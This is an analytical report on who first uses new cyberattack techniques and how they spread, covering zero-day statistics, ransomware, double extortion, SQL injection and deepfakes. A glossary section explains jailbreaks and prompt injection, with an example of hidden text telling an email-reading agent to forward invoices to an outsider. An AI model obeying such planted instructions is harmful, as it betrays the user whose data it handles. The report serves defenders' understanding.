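# Who uses new attack techniques first, and how fast others follow

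## What counts as a new attack technique, and when has it been adopted?

An attack technique is a general method that an attacker can reuse to break into, damage or deceive many computer systems. One example is encrypting a victim's files and demanding money for the key. Another is phoning a company's help desk and posing as an employee who has lost a password. A new technique usually starts with one kind of attacker. It may stay there, or it may spread to others until people with modest skills use it routinely. Buchanan (2016), in *The Dangerous Diffusion of Cyber Operations*, described this spread as diffusion, in which governments, criminals and others borrow methods and code that someone else pioneered.

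Defenders care about who uses a technique first and how quickly others follow. A bank can ignore a method that only intelligence services use, and only against foreign ministries, but not for long if criminals pick it up within months. Order and speed also matter for attacks on AI systems, many of which researchers demonstrated before anyone used them in real attacks. But we can't say that one group came first and another followed without deciding what counts as the same technique and which event counts as adoption.

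### Technique, exploit and tool

In 2013 intruders broke into the US Department of Labor's networks. They targeted a web page that Department of Energy staff working on nuclear-related illnesses often visited, and used it to attack those visitors' computers. Some analysts concluded that a state had sponsored or carried out the operation.

The technique in this case was to booby-trap a page that the intended victims already trusted. The exploit, meaning code or steps that take advantage of one particular flaw, targeted a memory-handling flaw in the browser Internet Explorer 8, listed as CVE-2013-1347 in the public catalogue of known software flaws. Buchanan recounts that once the operation came to light, the exploit code went into exploit kits, which are packaged tools that let less skilled people launch known exploits. Defenders also use such kits to test their own networks.

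An exploit loses its value sooner than a technique does. Microsoft issued a fix for the browser, and the exploit became less useful as people installed the fix, which many did slowly. The technique of booby-trapping a trusted page never depended on that browser and outlived the browser. DeSombre, Shires and colleagues (2021), in *Countering cyber proliferation*, also distinguish the exploit from the payload, the malicious program that runs once the exploit has given access. Attackers can copy either one without the other.

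How finely to divide techniques is partly a matter of judgement. The best-known attempt is ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour kept by MITRE, an American research organisation. *MITRE ATT&CK*, a paper by the catalogue's designers (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), treats a technique as the way an attacker reaches a short-term goal, and a procedure as the specific form a group gives it. For example, stealing passwords from a computer's operating system is a technique, and one Russian group's use of a particular scripting language to read them out of memory is a procedure. To decide whether a behaviour deserves its own entry, the MITRE team compare its objective, the actions involved, who uses it, what it requires, and how defenders would detect and stop it.

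How broadly a technique is defined affects who counts as first. Every attack is new if the definition is narrow enough, while hardly anything has been new for decades under a broad one. MITRE added a lower level of "sub-techniques" in 2020 because some of its entries had become very broad and others very narrow. Of its criteria, the comparison of defences is probably the most useful for studying spread, because defenders have little reason to treat a variant as new if the old countermeasures still work.

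### Five classes of attacker

State agencies are intelligence and military services. They want to steal secrets, watch opponents and sometimes commit sabotage, and they have government budgets and time to wait. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of a year's investigations by Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, reports a median of 14 days between break-in and detection across all cases, but 122 days for espionage. Secrecy matters a great deal to these agencies because discovery ends the operation and reveals the method to defenders.

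Commercial surveillance vendors sell spyware and exploits, mostly to governments. The Israeli company NSO Group is the best known. These vendors seek profit, but they share the spies' need for secrecy, because a phone maker that learns of the flaw behind a product can fix it. The vendor must then find or buy another flaw, which can be expensive. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) puts the market price of an undisclosed flaw at $5,000 to $500,000.

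Criminals want money, and generally want it soon. Buchanan compared them to burglars in a jewel shop who get in quickly, often through weak defences, and take what they can. Some had already learned to stay hidden for longer by 2016. Their budgets range from almost nothing to that of a sizeable company. They need secrecy only until they collect, and extortionists must tell the victim about the attack to get paid.

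Hobbyists attack out of curiosity, mischief or a wish for reputation. They have little money but plenty of spare time. They wrote most of the network worms of the early 2000s, which were programs that copied themselves from machine to machine. Those worms spread fast but did little once they arrived, according to SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026), a malware investigation by a security company's research arm.

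Researchers demonstrate attacks without hostile intent and are paid through salaries, grants or software companies' rewards for reporting flaws. They aim to publish their work, so the dates of their discoveries are easy to find. This report defines a technique's first user as the first attacker known to have used it against a real, unwilling target, so researchers don't count as first users.

Many attackers fit two classes. In 2014 Russia's Federal Security Service, the FSB, recruited Aleksey Belan, a criminal hacker already on the FBI's "Cyber's Most Wanted" list, to break into Yahoo and obtain credentials for at least 500 million email accounts. Google's analysts track another Russian example, a group called UNC4895 that has conducted both espionage and moneymaking operations. *Hand and Glove* (2025), a study from the German foreign-policy institute SWP, describes a broader arrangement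 in which Russian criminals are protected if they leave Russian targets alone and take on occasional tasks. China relies more on contractors, more than 100 companies according to SWP, and some of them appear to make money on the side by planting ransomware where they already have access for the state. Ransomware planted for profit is hard to distinguish from ransomware meant to disguise a state operation. In 2020 a researcher at one contractor, Sichuan Silence, attacked 81,000 firewalls and deployed ransomware to cover the intrusions when defenders began to clean up.

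A workable rule is to classify the operation rather than the person who carried it out. The Yahoo break-in counts as state use because the FSB ordered it, but anything Belan stole for himself counts as crime. The rule fails when outsiders don't know who gave the order, which is common.

### Stages of adoption, and the lags between them

A technique that spreads all the way passes through up to five datable stages:

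1. Someone publishes the idea.
2. Someone publishes a proof of concept, a demonstration that the attack works.
3. An attacker uses it against a real, unwilling target (first hostile use).
4. An attacker from a second class uses it.
5. It becomes commonplace.

Attackers often skip or reorder the early stages. For example, a state agency that invents a method in private reaches stage 3 without going through stages 1 and 2. The public demonstration may come years later, when a researcher rediscovers the method or analyzes a captured sample.

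If *T*₁ to *T*₅ are the dates of the stages, a lag is the difference between two of them. *T*₃ − *T*₂ is the time from demonstration to first hostile use, and it is negative when the attack came first. *T*₄ − *T*₃ is how long the first class had the technique to itself, and *T*₅ − *T*₃ is the time from first attack to routine use. A claim such as "criminals took two years" is unclear unless it specifies whether the two years began with a conference talk or with a spy's first break-in.

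Bilge and Dumitras list seven events in the timeline of a single flaw: the programming mistake, first exploitation, discovery by the maker, public disclosure, the release of detection signatures, the release of a fix, and the fix's installation on the last machine. Time-to-exploit is the number of days from the fix to the first known exploitation, and is negative when exploitation came first. A zero-day here is a flaw that attackers exploit before its maker has released a fix. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition for Google's annual count, but Bilge and Dumitras used public disclosure as the cut-off. A flaw disclosed on Monday, attacked on Tuesday and fixed on Friday is therefore a zero-day in Google's count but not in theirs, so totals from the two sources are not directly comparable.

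Existing scales cover parts of this ladder. Tenable's *CVSSv4 is Coming* explains that version 4 of CVSS, the standard system for scoring the severity of flaws, has labels for flaws with no known exploit, with a proof of concept and under attack. It has no label for who is attacking or how many attackers there are. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives public incident reports as the main source for the ATT&CK catalogue, which also takes in published research on the grounds that attackers often adopt new methods quickly. An ATT&CK entry therefore does not prove that attackers have used a technique.

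In this report, a technique is commonplace when several unrelated groups in at least two attacker classes use it, people can get it ready-made, and incident reports regularly mention it. Ransomware easily meets all three conditions. Criminal gangs and at least one Chinese state contractor have used it, developers supply it to affiliates who could not write it themselves, and investigators regularly encounter it. The first condition excludes a method used only by one country's intelligence service, even if ten of its units share it. The second excludes a technique that a few expert teams have each built from scratch but nobody else could reproduce. The third excludes tools that many people download but hardly anyone uses, though it may reflect changes late because it depends on what victims and security firms choose to publish.

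### Terms for attacks on AI systems

An AI-based defence is a protective system in which a trained model, not just a fixed list of rules, decides what to block or report. Spam filters work this way, as do malware scanners that judge a file by its resemblance to earlier malware. Chatbots often use a second model to screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Because the model learned from examples, it makes mistakes on inputs unlike them. An attacker can search for those mistakes, for instance by altering a malicious file until the scanner lets it through. Charrier and colleagues describe newer defences that go further, using AI agents to find unknown flaws and help patch them.

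An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools such as a browser, an email account or a command line. A plain chatbot returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent booking a flight opens the airline's site, fills in the form and pays. To do this it needs passwords and permissions, which anyone who takes control of the agent can also use. Kutscher describes malware called QUIETVAULT that looked for AI command-line tools already on a victim's machine and used them to run prepared prompts that searched for configuration files.

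A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its safeguards should make it refuse. Developers train models to decline requests for working malware, for example, and users have tried to get around that training by presenting the request as fiction or splitting it into steps that look harmless. The attacker is the user, who is trying to break the developer's rules. Because a jailbreak is text, it is easy to share, but a developer can also train the next model against it.

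Prompt injection is text that makes an AI system follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker can type it in (direct injection) or hide it in material the system will read, such as a web page or a shared document (indirect injection). For example, if an agent summarises someone's email, a stranger could send a message with a line of white text on a white background telling the agent to forward the latest invoices to an outside address. The agent may comply, because the model receives its instructions and the emails as one stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart. The user is then the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. An attacker can also combine the two by including a jailbreak in the hidden text to get past the model's refusals.

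### Why "first seen" is not "first used"

Every date given for a first hostile use is the date of the earliest use that somebody found, recognised and published. The actual first use may have been earlier.

The gap between a technique's first use and its public discovery can be very long. Until recently, the standard history of digital sabotage began with Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment and was discovered in 2010. In 2026, SentinelLABS described fast16, a program with components dating from the summer of 2005. It altered engineering and physics software in memory so that calculations came out slightly wrong, and it copied itself across a facility so that a second computer would give the same wrong answer. Someone had uploaded the main file to VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service, nearly ten years earlier, but almost none of its scanners flagged it. A build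 date does not show when attackers first used a program, but a second analysis, *Fast16*, found code tailored to up to ten versions of the target software, which suggests a long campaign rather than an abandoned experiment.

Bilge and Dumitras tried to measure the delay between first attack and disclosure for ordinary Windows flaws. They took malicious files that antivirus software had learned to recognise and searched for earlier downloads of the same files in records from 11 million computers. They found 18 zero-days, 11 of which nobody had previously identified as zero-days. Attacks had run for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and the researchers call their durations lower bounds because their records began only in 2008. The search missed most of the 43 zero-days that Symantec's analysts had listed over the same four years.

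Careful attackers also choose devices that defenders don't monitor. Most routers and other devices at the edge of a network cannot run detection software, which is why Charrier and colleagues think their count of zero-days in such devices is probably too low. Intruders using BRICKSTORM, a backdoor for these devices, stayed for nearly 400 days in some cases. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so evidence of the first day can be gone by the time investigators arrive.

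Even when a technique is discovered promptly, the class of attacker using it may be unknown. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for undisclosed flaws, listed 129 zero-day exploits found in use from 2014 onwards, but DeSombre and colleagues counted only 72 that had been publicly tied to a group. The other 57 can't help to show when a second class of attacker began using a technique. States that hire criminals or borrow their tools add to this uncertainty deliberately.

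Finally, security firms mainly see their own customers' machines and publish only part of what they see. *A tale of two cybers*, a study of 700 public threat reports from 2009 to 2018, found that 8 of the 629 commercial reports tracked the targeted use of commercial spyware. Over roughly the same period, the number of countries where the Citizen Lab, a university group in Toronto, detected spyware infrastructure rose from 12 to 51. Activists and journalists rarely buy expensive protection, so firms seldom publicize attacks on them.

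Some of these biases have opposite effects. Late discovery of quiet attacks makes states and spyware vendors seem to have adopted techniques later than they did. Selective publication favours novel methods and famous state groups, so it can hide an obscure criminal or hobbyist who used a technique before they did. The first effect seems larger for techniques that leave the victim unaware, and the second for techniques that are crude and need few resources.

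Late discovery can reverse the apparent order in which attackers adopted a technique. A hypothetical example is a technique for hiding in office printers, which lets an intruder return after the computers have been cleaned.

| Attacker | First use | Publication of the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| State group, against a ministry | March 2019 | December 2022 |
| Criminal gang, against retailers | June 2021 | July 2021 |

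The state group used the technique 27 months before the criminals did, but anyone ordering the cases by publication date would conclude that criminals invented it and spies copied it 17 months later. If the ministry's logs reach back to 2019, investigators can correct this mistake in the December report. If the logs reach back only to July 2022, investigators will write "active since at least July 2022", and the criminals will still appear to have been first, by 13 months. If nobody can identify who attacked the ministry, it will look as though only criminals have used the technique.

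## Who is first to exploit software flaws that nobody else knows?

Governments and the companies that sell to them are usually the first to exploit unknown flaws. Most of the evidence comes from zero-days, because every zero-day has a first user who found or bought the flaw before the software's maker released a fix. But a zero-day exploit is not a new technique, and its first user may be using a very old method. For example, Russian criminals who exploited an unknown flaw in the file archiver WinRAR in July 2025 still relied on people opening malicious files.

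### Google's count by attacker class

Google's annual review has the best count by attacker class. For 2025, Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days and attributed 42 of them. The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026) splits these 42 into 18 for commercial surveillance vendors, 15 for state espionage groups and 9 for criminals. Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* (2026) lists 15 firm cases for vendors and 12 for states, so three attributions in each of these two groups are only likely.

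Vendors had never before ranked above state espionage groups in Google's count, though *We're All in this Together* (Stone, Semrau and Sadowski, 2024) reports that the two tied in 2023. The Hacker News (2025) reported most of the breakdown for 2024, and CPO Magazine reported the remaining four cases, which Google linked to groups it had not yet categorised.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
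| Zero-days, as first published | 97 | 75 | 90 |
| Attributed | 58 | 34 | 42 |
| Surveillance vendors | 24 | 8 | 18 |
| State espionage groups | 24 | 15 | 15 |
| Criminals | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Mixed or uncategorised | – | 6 | – |

The 2024 figure for states includes five zero-days used by North Korean groups that both spy and steal money. The six mixed or uncategorised cases include two from Russian criminal groups that also spy.

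Vendors moved ahead of states in 2025 because their total recovered from a low 2024, while the states' total stayed at 15. Vendors' 18 zero-days were still fewer than their 24 in 2023, and their share of attributed cases was 43%, close to the 41% of 2023. The 2024 dip may be partly because vendors had become better at hiding and so harder to identify, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Although the states' total didn't change, Chinese groups went from five zero-days to at least ten, while North Korean groups went from five to none.

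The more lasting change is that governments can now be first without developing their own attack tools. James Sadowski, one of the Google analysts, told Decipher (2026) that vendors often sell everything an attack needs, from the exploits to the tools for extracting a victim's data. A government once had to invest heavily to develop all this itself. Most of the vendors that Google tracks sell mainly to states, so governments were probably behind most of the 33 zero-days attributed to vendors and state groups in 2025. Vendors and state groups together accounted for 79% of attributed cases that year, compared with 83% in 2023.

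### What the unattributed cases could change

Google combines its own investigations with published reports that it considers reliable. The count covers only flaws that somebody has detected and disclosed, and it changes as Google learns of old cases. Google has since raised its totals to 100 for 2023 and 78 for 2024.

Counting flaws rather than attacks favours vendors, because an attack on a phone often needs several flaws. Four sets of exploits used against iPhones in 2023 relied on a total of 12 flaws, and two of the sets belonged to customers of the vendors Variston and Intellexa. Charrier and colleagues note that attacks combining three or more flaws pushed up the phone total in 2025, as did researchers' greater success in recovering every flaw in an attack. If vendors' 18 zero-days came from six attack methods using three flaws each, state groups could easily have had more methods even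 with fewer flaws in total.

The 48 unattributed cases could also reverse the order of vendors and states. If all 48 belonged to one class, vendors would have 66 of the 90 cases, or states 63, or criminals 57. Those extremes are implausible, but states need only four more of the 48 than vendors to take the lead. If criminals had the same share of the 48 as of the attributed cases, they would have about 10, and states would lead with 21 of the remaining 38. Even without the unattributed cases, states would lead if two of the three "likely" vendor cases were really the work of states.

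Criminals are much further behind. To become the largest class, they would need at least 22 of the 48 unattributed cases, a share more than double their share of the attributed ones. Even that would be enough only if neither of the other classes took much more than half of the rest. To outnumber vendors and states together, criminals would need 37. The count is therefore good evidence that government-linked attackers use most zero-days first, but weak evidence that vendors do so more often than states.

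Criminals probably make up a smaller share of the unattributed cases than of the attributed ones, because extortionists, unlike spies, have to reveal themselves. But a criminal who uses a flaw quietly, say to steal cryptocurrency, could easily remain unidentified too. There is no way to calculate a bound for flaws that nobody has detected.

Recorded Future's *H1 2025 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2025) also attributed over half of the exploitation campaigns it observed in the first half of 2025 to state-sponsored groups. That figure isn't limited to zero-days, so it doesn't show who exploits flaws first.

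### Why states and vendors lead on phones and network equipment

A modern phone separates apps from one another and from the operating system. An attacker who exploits a browser flaw through a malicious web page gains control only of a walled-off area called a sandbox. The attacker needs a second flaw to escape it, and often a third to take over the operating system. The Hacker News reported that about 90% of the attack sequences, or exploit chains, that used several zero-days in 2024 targeted mobile devices.

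Vendors specialise in these chains. Stone and colleagues attributed 24 of the 37 phone and browser zero-days of 2023 to vendors, but no Windows zero-days. The researchers knew that one vendor, Candiru, had a chain for Windows, but had recovered only its first stage.

Phone and browser makers have made chains more expensive. Half of the known exploitable bugs in Google's Chrome browser once came from one type of memory error, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. Google added a protection against this error, and none of the eight Chrome zero-days in 2023 was of that type. Fixing one flaw can also disable a whole chain until the attacker finds a replacement.

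The value of such a chain depends on how long it stays secret, and each use puts the secret at risk. If each victim brings a probability *p* that someone discovers the exploit, the probability that it is still secret after *n* victims is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a chain costs $3 million and *p* is one in a thousand:

| | Government | Criminal gang |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | 20 | 2,000 |
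| Cost per victim | $150,000 | $1,500 |
| Chance that the exploit is still secret | 98% | 14% |

A government may consider $150,000 cheap for access to a foreign minister's phone. To profit, a criminal gang must make more than $1,500 from each of 2,000 ordinary phones, and it will probably lose the exploit before it has finished. A vendor can divide the cost among several customers, although each customer adds victims and therefore risk. The vendor also needs replacement exploits ready. Intellexa has repeatedly developed new zero-days as phone makers fixed the old ones, according to Decipher.

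Some attackers settle for less access to avoid the cost of a chain. Charrier and colleagues describe image files, apparently sent over WhatsApp, that exploited a single flaw in the software Samsung phones use to read pictures. The flaw exposed all the photos and videos stored on the phone but did not give control of the whole device. Google has not confirmed that anyone used this flaw before the fix, but two zero-days in its 2025 count worked under the same conditions.

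High costs don't explain why states lead in exploiting unknown flaws in network equipment. Firewalls and remote-access devices often contain simple mistakes, such as running text sent by a stranger as a system command, and these are easier to exploit than a phone's memory is to corrupt. Even when attackers need to combine several flaws, some of them can already be known. In late 2025, Google obtained an exploit that combined three flaws in a SonicWall remote-access device, two of which the manufacturer had already fixed. The exploit could still work on devices whose owners had not installed the updates.

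These poorly monitored devices attract spies because they can stay on them for a long time, and a single device can give them access to an entire organisation. A Chinese group that Google tracks as UNC3886 was exploiting a flaw in VMware's server software by late 2021, but the flaw only became public in 2023. Just over half of the zero-days attributed to state groups in 2025 were in security and edge devices. Chinese spies may also be using their access to find more flaws. In the BRICKSTORM campaign, they targeted technology companies' intellectual property, possibly including source code that they could search for new zero-days.

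Since these exploits are comparatively cheap, criminals can compete for them. In 2023 affiliates of two ransomware gangs, Akira and LockBit, separately exploited the same flaw in Cisco's firewall software before there was a fix.

### When criminals strike first

Cl0p is the clearest case of criminals using zero-days first and on a large scale. It is an extortion brand used mainly by a group that Google calls FIN11, which exploited zero-days in four of the five years from 2021 to 2025. The group's early targets were programs that companies use to exchange large files. Between late 2020 and early 2021, it exploited several unknown flaws in one such product, Accellion's File Transfer Appliance.

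The largest campaign began in late May 2023, when the group used an unknown flaw in MOVEit Transfer to copy files from servers around the world. The security firm Emsisoft eventually counted more than 2,700 affected organisations. Many of them had never used MOVEit but had given their data to a supplier that did.

In 2025 an attacker claiming to belong to Cl0p attacked Oracle E-Business Suite, which companies use to manage finances, orders and staff. Charrier and colleagues date the first confirmed exploitation to 9 August, weeks before Oracle had a fix, and found suspicious activity from 10 July. The attacker began sending extortion emails to executives only in late September. The Record reported that the emails went to hundreds of organisations, while TechCrunch reported that dozens lost data, including Harvard and American Airlines. The attacker kept the exploit secret for about seven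 weeks, which shows that criminals as well as spies can be patient.

All these products store valuable data where attackers can reach it from the internet. Stone and colleagues point out that an intruder in a file-transfer program does not need to move through the rest of the network, because the program already holds the sensitive files. Oracle's suite similarly gives an intruder direct access to personnel and financial records. Many organisations run the same version, so one exploit works against all of them and the cost per victim is low.

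The gang can also steal most of the files before revealing itself. A fix prevents further theft, but the gang still has the files and can threaten to publish them. A spyware customer who wants to follow a journalist's messages for a year loses much more when a fix arrives. Extortion can also pay for the next exploit, and Stone and colleagues think criminals probably reinvest the money this way.

Four ransomware families other than Cl0p used four other zero-days in 2023. The criminals behind the WinRAR attacks of July 2025, who overlap with the Russian gang Evil Corp, also used a zero-day, the first time Google had seen them break in with one. At least one other group, which spies and steals, used the same flaw at around the same time, so it is hard to say who was first.

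Figures from VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, seem to show criminals playing a much bigger role. According to a summary on longform.social, attackers used more than half of the 39 flaws linked to ransomware in 2025 as zero-days. That is at least 20, while Google attributed only nine zero-days to criminals of any kind. The two companies are probably counting different things. VulnCheck's group can include a flaw that a spy exploited first and a ransomware gang adopted months later, whereas Google attributes the zero-day use itself. But about a third of the 39 had no public or commercial exploit code by January 2026, which suggests that some gangs write their own exploits and keep them private.

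### Have AI-found flaws changed the shares?

Attackers exploited more zero-days per month in 2026, but there is no good evidence yet that the shares of the three classes have changed. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January 2025 to August 2026. Mascellino (2026) reports in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* that the average rose from eight zero-days a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026. That makes about 88 in eight months, almost as many as in all of 2025. August had 22, and without it the 2026 average would have been about nine.

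Exploitation of flaws that already had fixes grew faster. Google counted 141 exploited flaws of both kinds in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Markovic, 2026, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*), and the zero-day share fell from about 70% to a little over 60%. In VulnCheck's data, the share of known exploited flaws that attackers had exploited on or before the day of publication also fell, from 29% in 2025 (VulnCheck, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H 2026*) to 23% in the first half of 2026 (Garrity, 2026). Google suggests that attackers may be using AI to analyse fixes and turn them into exploits. None of these figures separates states, vendors and criminals.

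So far, attackers have exploited flaws discovered by AI tools about as often as other flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found evidence of exploitation for 14 of 1,061 AI-discovered flaws, or 1.3%, compared with 1.4% of flaws in general. Google found that half of the flaws it identified as AI-discovered would let an attacker run code remotely on the victim's machine, compared with 26% of others. It attributes much of the difference to researchers, who tend to aim their AI agents at critical systems.

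These figures mostly describe flaws that defenders found and reported. If an attacker uses AI to find a flaw and doesn't report it, the flaw appears in the data only when someone detects the attack, and even then investigators may not realise AI was involved. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes one zero-day exploit that its analysts believe an attacker developed with AI and planned to use widely.

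If AI does make unknown flaws easier to find, criminals will probably gain first in business software like MOVEit, where a single flaw can expose thousands of organisations. Gains against phones should take longer, because an attacker usually needs a chain of several flaws. Software makers can use the same tools to find flaws before attackers do, which could shorten the life of the exploits that states and vendors are keeping secret.

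## Which techniques did criminals, hobbyists or researchers use before states did?

Criminals or hobbyists were the first known users of ransomware, double extortion and deepfakes, and probably of SQL injection. Criminals also made the ClickFix trick common, although a Russian state group had tried something very similar almost a year earlier. The common belief that new attacks start with intelligence services and then spread to everyone else fits zero-days fairly well, but it fits techniques that need no secret flaw much less well.

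*Cyber Mercenaries*, Maurer's study of how states use hackers who don't work for them, says people outside government were ahead of states from the beginning of the internet. A graduate student wrote the Morris worm, which led to the creation of the first computer emergency response team. In 1986 German hackers searched thousands of American computer files and sold what they stole to the KGB, which had not developed the method itself.

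### Ransomware

In December 1989 thousands of people received a floppy disk in the post that promised to estimate their risk of catching AIDS. The sender had used the subscriber list of a British computer magazine and a list from a World Health Organization conference. After about 90 restarts, the program scrambled the names of the computer's files and printed a demand for a $189 "licensing fee". The Los Angeles Times' *AIDS Data Disk Has PC-Damaging Virus* reported that Scotland Yard counted at least 10,000 disks within days. WGBH's *the strange history of ransomware* (2017) puts the total at 20,000. In January 1990 London police applied for a warrant to arrest Joseph Popp, an American evolutionary biologist, for blackmail, according to the trade journal Virus Bulletin (1990).

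The same key scrambled and restored the file names, and the program contained that key, so anyone who took the program apart could undo the damage without paying.

Young and Yung (1996), in *Cryptovirology*, showed how to remove this weakness. They reasoned that victims can always examine a virus they have caught, so a victim with unlimited computing power could reverse any damage that its author could. But real victims have limited computing power, and public-key encryption exploits that limit. It locks data with a public key and unlocks it with a separate private key, which would take far too long to work out from the public one. A virus that carries only the public key can therefore lock files without containing anything that would unlock them.

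Young and Yung built such a virus and tested it on a Macintosh, taking care that it did not escape. They described the full scheme again in a 2017 retrospective, also titled *Cryptovirology*:

1. The attacker creates a public key and a private key, and puts only the public key in the virus.
2. On each victim's machine, the virus generates a random key *k* and encrypts the files with it.
3. The virus encrypts *k* with the public key, erases the original *k*, and displays a ransom note containing the encrypted copy.
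4. The victim sends the attacker the payment and the encrypted copy. The attacker recovers *k* with the private key and sends it back.

Because *k* is different on every machine, a victim who pays can't help anyone else. The private key never leaves the attacker.

Few people took the warning seriously. Young and Yung recall being told that no victim would ever pay, and that an attacker would gain no more from the scheme than from deleting the hard drive. Criminals tried it in the 2000s. A program called Gpcode was using public-key encryption by 2006, but its creators had no convenient way to collect money anonymously.

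CryptoLocker, which appeared in September 2013, made the technique profitable on a large scale. It spread through Gameover ZeuS, an existing network of infected computers that criminals used to rob bank accounts. Fox-IT's *cryptolocker ransomware intelligence report* (2014) explains that some bank fraudsters were then moving to ransomware and other schemes because these were less risky than online banking fraud. Victims could pay in bitcoin. By April 2014 CryptoLocker had infected more than 234,000 machines, according to estimates reported by SecurityWeek. eWeek's *Law Enforcement Crackdown Targets Gameover Botnet, Cryptolocker* gives the US Justice Department's figure of more than $27 million in ransoms.

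CryptoLocker came 23 years and 9 months after the AIDS disk, and about 17 years after Young and Yung's demonstration. States were using ransomware by May 2017 at the latest, more than 27 years after the AIDS disk but less than four years after CryptoLocker. That month, the WannaCry worm, which the US and British governments attributed to North Korea, locked more than 200,000 computers.

An intelligence service that wants to read a ministry's email for years has no reason to reveal itself by locking the ministry's files, so the 27-year gap doesn't show that states took that long to learn the technique. North Korea's hackers, unusually, also steal money for their government, so a criminal technique was more useful to North Korea than to most states.

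### Double extortion

Young and Yung recommended regular backups as a defence against ransomware. A company with good backups can wipe its machines, restore the files and refuse to pay. Double extortion gets round this defence because the attacker copies the files before encrypting them and threatens to publish the copies.

Criminals who spread the Chimera ransomware in Germany in 2015 threatened to publish victims' files, but there is no good evidence that they had taken any. The Maze group carried out such a threat in November 2019. It had broken into Allied Universal, an American security company, and released about 700 megabytes of its documents when the company missed the payment deadline. In December the group opened a website that named companies that had not paid.

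Other gangs copied Maze quickly. REvil, one of the largest at the time, published a victim's files in January 2020, about two months after Maze. By the end of 2020 the security firm Emsisoft had counted at least 17 other groups that published stolen data. Besides the software they already used to break in, they needed only somewhere to store the files and a website to display them. The threat also worked better once the public had seen a gang carry it out, so each publication helped the next gang negotiate.

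A state-linked group followed about 12 months later. In November 2020, attackers using the name Pay2Key encrypted the files of Israeli companies and published stolen data from those that refused to pay. Security researchers linked the campaign to an Iranian group. US agencies later described Pay2Key as an information operation meant mainly to undermine Israeli security rather than to make money. The Iranians apparently adopted the criminals' method mainly to embarrass victims in public, which had been a side effect for the criminals.

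A broader definition would put a state first. In November 2014, hackers whom the FBI linked to North Korea emailed executives at Sony Pictures to demand money, then destroyed data on the company's computers and published its internal files. The attack combined theft, a demand and damage five years before Maze did. Unlike Maze, these hackers offered no key to restore the data, so Sony could not have recovered its files by paying. Their attack also did not start a wave of criminal imitators, whereas Maze's did.

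Microsoft found that 33% of the attacks its incident responders investigated in 2025 included extortion, while 19% involved ransomware or other destructive activity. Some extortionists now evidently skip encryption and rely on stolen data alone, as Cl0p did with MOVEit.

### SQL injection

Many websites keep their data in a database and query it in a language called SQL. When a visitor types a name into a form, a badly written site inserts the text directly into its SQL command, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead can change what the command does. For example, a login page may search the database for accounts whose name and password match what the visitor typed. Adding the condition "or 1 = 1", which is always true, can make every account match.

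A hacker known as Rain Forest Puppy described the problem in the online magazine *Phrack* in December 1998. *Reaction to New Security Threat Class* (Elovici and Rokach, 2014) dates the first reported incident to 1996 in its text but to 1998 in its table of milestones. It cites the same *Phrack* article for both dates, so 1998 is the safer date.

Large thefts followed years later. In September 2004, five years and nine months after the *Phrack* article, an intruder used SQL injection to get into CardSystems, an American card payment processor, and installed programs that collected card data. In the best-known case, US prosecutors charged Albert Gonzalez and others in 2009 with stealing more than 130 million card numbers from companies including Heartland Payment Systems, which they had entered by SQL injection in December 2007.

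The delay probably had more to do with the supply of targets than with the difficulty of the technique, which a teenager could learn in an afternoon. Thieves first needed valuable databases they could reach through websites, and buyers for millions of card numbers. Smaller thefts surely happened before 2004, and most left no public record.

State use is even harder to date. The security company McAfee found SQL injection in an espionage campaign from China that began in November 2009 and targeted oil and energy companies, but nobody has shown that the Chinese government ordered it. The evidence is firmer for the summer of 2016, when Russian military intelligence used SQL injection to take voter records from the Illinois election board. A May 2025 advisory published by IC3, the FBI's centre for reports of internet crime, lists SQL injection among the ways the same Russian service still gets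 into corporate networks.

These dates don't prove that criminals came before states. A spy who copied a database in 2001 would have left the original in place and sent no ransom note, and few websites then kept records that would have revealed the theft. In the public record, a hobbyist published the technique and criminals used it in the first big cases.

### Deepfakes

A deepfake is a video, image or recording in which an AI model makes a real person appear to do or say something they didn't. Academic researchers demonstrated convincing versions first. In 2016 a team transferred one person's facial expressions onto another person's face in live video, and in 2017 another team produced video of Barack Obama with lip movements generated from an audio track.

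A hobbyist was the first person known to use neural-network face-swapping against unwilling people. In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses, which the news site Motherboard reported on that December. The method trained one network to compress pictures of two people's faces into a short description of pose and expression, and a separate network for each person to rebuild their face from that description. Feeding one person's description into the other person's network swapped the faces. This needed only free software, a gaming graphics card and a few hundred pictures, which are easy to find for a film star.

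Within about two months, another user had packaged the method as an application that required no programming. Reddit banned the forum in February 2018, but the software was already circulating.

Fraud came next. In March 2019 the head of a British energy company transferred €220,000 after a phone call from someone who sounded like the chief executive of its German parent company. The firm's insurer said the caller had used software to imitate the voice. If so, criminals followed hobbyists after about 15 months, though they cloned a voice rather than swapping a face. Fraud on a comparable scale with deepfake video took longer. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were fakes.

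In March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers put a deepfake on the website of a Ukrainian television channel. It showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling his soldiers to lay down their arms. The head didn't quite match the body, and Zelensky published a denial the same day. Russia is the obvious suspect because its government stood to gain, but nobody has publicly proved who made the video. If a state made it, that was four years and three months after the first Reddit videos.

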